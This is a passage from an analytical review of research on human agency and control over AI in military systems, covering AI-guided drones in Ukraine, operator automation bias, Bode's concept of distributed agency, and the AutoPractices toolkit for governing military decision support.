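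Jamming has since given both armies a strong reason to rely less on the operator. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") describes the growing use of AI-equipped drones in the war and explains why electronic warfare may become less effective against them. An operator can select a target on the video, and AI software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it for the last part of the flight, so jamming the radio link at that stage no longer stops the attack.

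Russia uses drones and missiles that can lock on to a target automatically and continue after losing contact with the operator, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"). If a person chose the target, such a weapon is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here. But the operator can't abort the attack after losing contact, even if a civilian walks into view. Bode and Watts had recommended that munitions deactivate or destroy themselves when they lose contact. These weapons instead keep going, which is the purpose of the technology for an army facing heavy jamming.

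Molfar and AIN also cite Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose targets themselves. If these reports are correct, Russia now has autonomous weapon systems, though not all of them are loitering munitions. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but it can also examine their wreckage, which is better evidence than manufacturers' sales material.

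The evidence about Ukraine's own weapons is less clear. Kovalenko (2025), in *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни* ("Ukrainian AI drones are changing the course of the war"), summarised a Financial Times report about drones striking Russian targets without a pilot. A drone can fly without a pilot and attack a target that a person selected, so this alone doesn't show that Ukraine lets drones choose their targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote that the war was speeding up the move toward full autonomy.

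The newer evidence supports Bode and Watts's prediction that armies might be tempted to use a latent capability. Their finding that AI was rare in these weapons is now out of date, and a ban on machine learning in targeting would require armies to give up something they already use in battle. The problem with target profiles remains. LB.ua discusses dummy targets as a way to fool AI guidance, and software that mistakes a dummy for a tank could also mistake a civilian vehicle for one.

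### What the operator can judge

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person can judge well. Bode and Watts observe that advertisements show operators in calm, orderly surroundings, while a soldier who launches a munition from a backpack may be close to the fighting and in danger. Under that stress, automation bias may lead the soldier to accept a target without checking it properly.

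Time pressure makes this worse. Elbit, which makes the SkyStriker, says an operator can abort until two seconds before impact, but this helps only if the operator notices the problem in time. An Elbit official described the control process as "really just dragging and dropping an icon", but a simple interface doesn't make the judgement easier. The manufacturer of the Polish Warmate claims one person can control ten at once. If several find targets at the same time, the operator has to divide a few seconds between them.

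Operators also need to understand when the software is likely to be wrong. Ukrainian crews appear to have had a week's training on the American Phoenix Ghost, and it is unclear how much of it, if any, covered the system's weaknesses. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a Radio Svoboda piece on Ukrainian forces, a speaker praises AI for marking a target a kilometre away that the person may not see. This is useful to a pilot, but someone who can't see the target can't tell whether the software has identified it correctly.

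Bode and Watts based their concerns about over-trust, time pressure and poor understanding on air defence failures and earlier research on automation. They had no direct observations of people operating loitering munitions, so they could identify the likely problems but not how soldiers deal with them. HuMach later took up the question of how people and AI systems shape military decisions together.

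## HuMach and the idea of distributed agency

HuMach studies people's wider ability to decide and act, not just operators' control over an attack. Bode explains the thinking behind it most fully in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

### Why agency instead of control

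The debate about human control at first focused mostly on the last step before an attack, when someone approves or vetoes a target. Bode objects that by then, other people and their software have already chosen and processed the data and narrowed down the options. Approving the result may then be only nominal control. She also argues that the idea of a human in the loop takes too little account of how a machine influences the person working with it.

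The machine's influence on the person is a better reason to drop the word "control" than the neglect of earlier stages, which is not sufficient because other researchers had already extended the idea of control to a system's whole life cycle, from early research to retirement. The word suggests that someone directs a tool from outside, but an officer who has just read a ranked list of targets may see the battlefield differently because of it. Nadibaidze made a similar point in a talk about HuMach, Lund University's *Conceptualizing the Human Role in Warfare* (2025). She argued that interacting with machines helps form the capacities people need to control them.

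In the brief, human agency means people's capacity to act and to make reasoned choices, which their society and culture influence. Bode's team has used more practical definitions elsewhere. AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, which the team sent to the United Nations in 2025, defines human agency as people's ability to understand a system and its effects in context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act "in a way where responsibility is guaranteed".

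The AutoPractices Project kept the first two elements in its 2026 toolkit but replaced the last with the ability to affect how the system is used. This is an improvement because a person can have responsibility without influence. For example, a commander may be legally responsible for a strike but have no practical way to stop it. Under the toolkit's definition, this commander lacks agency.

### How people and machines share agency

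Armed forces often describe "human-machine teaming" as a division of labour. In 2018 the British Ministry of Defence proposed giving people and machines the tasks each does best. Bode traces this approach to lists of human and machine strengths that have influenced engineers since at least the 1970s. Critics of these lists point out that giving a task to a machine also changes the person's job, as Bode and Watts had found with Patriot crews.

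Bode proposes the concept of *distributed agency*, which arises from the interaction of people and machines and cannot be assigned to either alone. She draws on actor-network theory, an approach in the social study of science and technology that counts anything taking part in a process as a potential actor. On this view, a program has agency if it takes part in the process that produces a decision, even if it has no intentions or consciousness.

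The machine's part also depends on people whom a soldier using the system does not see. In their April 2024 essay *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*, Bode and Nadibaidze mention the programmers who set an algorithm's basic parameters, the workers who label its training data and the people whose data it learns from.

Bode places different forms of distributed agency on a spectrum, with human agency at one end and machine agency at the other. What she places on it are *practices*, or ways of using a system, so the same software can appear in more than one place. Suppose that a headquarters has a decision support system that combines drone footage, intercepted messages and location data:

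- **Sorting data.** The system groups the material by place and time. An analyst reads it, decides what is important and works out whether anything in it is a military target. Most of the judgement is still the analyst's.
- **Nominating targets.** The system uses the same material to produce a ranked list of targets, which an officer accepts or rejects. The software has now done much of the analyst's work, and the officer may never consider a possibility that is not on the list.

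Bode suggests that a shift towards machine agency may be less of a problem in data processing than in target nomination. This is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on the task alone. Sorting can also influence a decision, because the analyst may never see what the software has filtered out. An officer with an hour and access to the original footage may judge a nominated target better than a hurried analyst judges sorted data.

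Bode wants armed forces to map their practices on the spectrum and track how they change. But she doesn't say how to measure where a practice falls, so two researchers could place the same one differently. The spectrum also doesn't fit well with the idea it is meant to illustrate. A line between two poles suggests that the machine gains whatever agency the person loses, but Bode and Nadibaidze had argued that the outcome need not be zero-sum. Software that finds a civilian convoy in hours of footage, for example, gives a commander a choice they would not otherwise have had.

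### The room to question a machine

*Deliberative space* is easier to study. When she won the HuMach grant, Bode told Jørgensen that by this term she meant the extent to which soldiers can critically assess or question an AI system's output. Researchers can ask how much time an officer had, whether they could check the original data and whether their superiors would have tolerated a refusal.

Several things can reduce this space. Automation bias grows stronger under stress. An officer with more data than they can read needs software to process it, and commanders who want to fight "at machine speed" may see human deliberation as a delay. Systems that recommend actions also narrow the options people consider. In its submission to the UN, the AutoNorms team adds anchoring bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received.

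Armed forces are also likely to use several connected systems at once. One may identify a vehicle, another may predict where it is going, and a third may recommend a weapon. A person could respond sensibly to each output but have little influence over the attack as a whole. Researchers who looked only at the final approval would miss this, so there is a practical reason to study agency across the whole process.

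### Does machine agency let people off?

If part of the agency belongs to a machine, a commander might blame the machine for an unlawful attack, even though international law holds people responsible and a program cannot stand trial. Bode acknowledges that distributed agency reinforces existing concerns about "responsibility gaps", cases in which no person seems fully answerable for what a system did.

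She replies that recognising distributed agency does not mean giving up the demand for human judgement. Armed forces have to recognise how machines influence decisions before they can protect people's capacity to make them. She also argues that the usual picture of a human in the loop can misplace blame. The person at the end of the process may become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence.

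The Patriot case supports this reply. People wrote the software's criteria and trained the crew, so an investigator can hold them responsible along with the lieutenant who made the decision, without assigning any responsibility to the machine.

Bode answers the charge that her idea excuses people, but she doesn't say how a court should divide responsibility among them. She mentions legal scholars who propose sharing it between designers and users, without working out such a scheme herself.

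### What HuMach set out to study

According to the Center for War Studies, HuMach aims to develop concepts of distributed agency in war, investigate how human-machine interaction affects deliberative space, and identify what kind of governance this requires. The project uses practices as a "sensitising concept", which guides what researchers look for without fixing in advance what they will find.

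Its main empirical subject is the responsible AI agenda. Two initiatives from 2023 are central to this agenda. The United States issued a political declaration, which 50 other states had endorsed by January 2024. More than 55 states supported a call to action from a summit that the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted in The Hague.

For HuMach, the agenda has the advantage of covering decision support and other military uses of AI as well as autonomous weapons. But Bode and Nadibaidze found its guidance vague. Most participants in The Hague agreed that states should be responsible, but not on how to be. The principles call for human oversight and suitable training without specifying how people and machines should interact. Governments that want to avoid binding rules can therefore endorse the principles and interpret them as they like.

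The Center for War Studies wanted to examine practices as well as policies in the three planned cases, the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The practices will be harder to study, since armed forces may promise human judgement in a policy that doesn't show whether an officer has time to exercise it. Bode says it is unclear whether armed forces outside the West share the view of machines as tools under human direction, and studying three Western countries can't settle that.

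The team first met in Boston in October 2024. HuMach then presented Bode's policy brief on social media as its own work, followed by a blog post by Nadibaidze on the limits of "meaningful human control". In Utrecht in summer 2025, Bode presented a paper on control and agency that she had written with Nadibaidze and Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI. The AutoPractices toolkit cites a very similarly titled 2025 preprint by the same three people, which is probably a version of this paper.

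HuMach's work in its first year was therefore mainly conceptual. Nadibaidze has since published on related subjects. Her publications listed by the Balsillie School include a 2026 article with R. Vanderborght on how virtual demonstrations of decision support systems shape perceptions of war. The article fits HuMach's subject, but that doesn't show which grant paid for it.

| | AutoNorms | HuMach |
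|---|---|---|
| Question | How do practices with AI weapons change norms on the use of force? | How does working with AI change people's capacity to decide and act in war? |
| Technology | Mainly weapons with autonomous functions; later also decision support | AI in military decision-making, including decision support and weapons |
| States | China, Japan, Russia and the United States; later also France and India | United States, United Kingdom and Switzerland (planned) |
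| Methods | Weapons catalogues, published documents, observation of UN meetings and talks with officials | Conceptual work and study of the responsible AI agenda, including states' policies and practices |
| Funder | European Research Council | Independent Research Fund Denmark |
| Outputs | Book, journal articles, weapons reports, 2024 review of decision support, 2025 UN submission | 2025 policy brief, blog, talks and paper on control and agency |

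### Work that crosses the boundary

Although AutoNorms funded their review, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) link many of the risks they discuss to distributed agency. Their cases are the American Project Maven, the war in Ukraine and the war between Israel and Hamas. For the last, they include reports about the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy.

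Decision support is not new, and the review distinguishes older programs from ones that learn from data. An older program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and will always give the same answer for the same figures. A machine learning system might use a person's contacts to predict whether they have links to a terrorist organisation. An officer can check the range with a calculator, but the prediction is much harder to check, and a wrong one could get someone killed.

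By September 2024, most reported uses were in planning and carrying out military operations, and there were few details about uses in higher strategy. Nadibaidze and colleagues relied on published sources, supplemented by discussions at meetings, and could seldom tell what part a system had played in a particular attack. They object that the word "support" implies the software helps, when it may weaken a person's judgement. They recommend practical guidance and training to help people assess the software's output, along with international governance, possibly including binding rules.

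AutoNorms' submission to the UN also draws on both projects. The General Assembly had asked for views on military AI with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, so the team wrote about decision support. It used the idea of distributed agency and cited Bode's policy brief. It also argued that the way states design and use these systems influences what they come to accept as adequate human oversight, which applies AutoNorms' account of how practices make norms to decision-support software.

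Bode gives the same account in the policy brief, warning that unregulated interaction between people and machines can create norms that lead armed forces to accept a reduced human role as normal. The human-machine interaction that HuMach studies may therefore be a cause of the changes that AutoNorms studies. If officers regularly approve a machine's targets after a quick look, this affects their own agency and may also lead their service to accept a quick look as enough.

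Funding statements don't always show which single project a paper belongs to. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) examines agency across a system's life cycle as states start to turn broad principles into practice. Bode and her colleagues describe the article as part of AutoNorms, but the University of Southern Denmark's *Governing AI technologies in weapon systems from the bottom up* also lists it as an output of AutoPractices.

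### AutoPractices and its toolkit

AutoPractices began as an attempt to apply AutoNorms' findings. According to CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies*, the reasoning was that if existing practices have created a norm of reduced human control, better ones could create a better norm. Engineers, officers and officials could start improving practices without waiting for a treaty.

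Nadibaidze and Bode initially prepared the team's *Map of Practices*, published in September 2025. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team used an online survey and interviews to ask specialists how to protect human agency. It grouped their answers into eight themes, such as testing, training and the ability to intervene, and linked these to nine stages in a system's life. The team then discussed a draft with the participants at two workshops.

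One participant suggested that contracts should let users demand free modifications if changing conditions made a system harder to control. Others wanted to slow down the use of AI so that people had time to assess its output. But the map allows an exception for "absolutely time critical" situations, such as defence against a fast incoming threat. The exception is understandable, but it covers air defence, where AutoNorms had found some of its clearest evidence of nominal control.

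The toolkit followed in January 2026. One of its main recommendations is to set limits on a system's use early in its life. For example, an armed force could decide before development that a program may sort intelligence but not nominate people as targets. Designers could then leave out the targeting function, so that officers would not have to resist using it during a battle.

The toolkit also recommends regular feedback between the people involved at different stages. Operators can report recurring mistakes to developers, and developers can give operators the kind of warnings about software weaknesses that Patriot crews had lacked.

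These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on the experience and opinions of specialists the team selected. The team did not test whether crews that follow the recommendations make better decisions. The toolkit is also voluntary, so it cannot make an armed force give up speed when that force believes its enemy will not.

Bode brought the toolkit to informal exchanges on military AI at the UN in Geneva on 16 June 2026. In her notes for the session, Bode (2026) used decision support as an example of nominal control, because operators can make the final decision on targets without really assessing them. She proposed two remedies from the toolkit. Armed forces should connect users with those who worked on earlier stages and give users ways to challenge a system's output, for example by checking it against other intelligence. They should also keep consistent records, so that everyone in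 the chain of command knows the risks and it is clear how those responsible used the system.

Checking against other intelligence would directly enlarge an officer's deliberative space, but only if the other source is independent. In the connected networks Bode describes, two reports that agree may depend on the same sensor or the same faulty classification.
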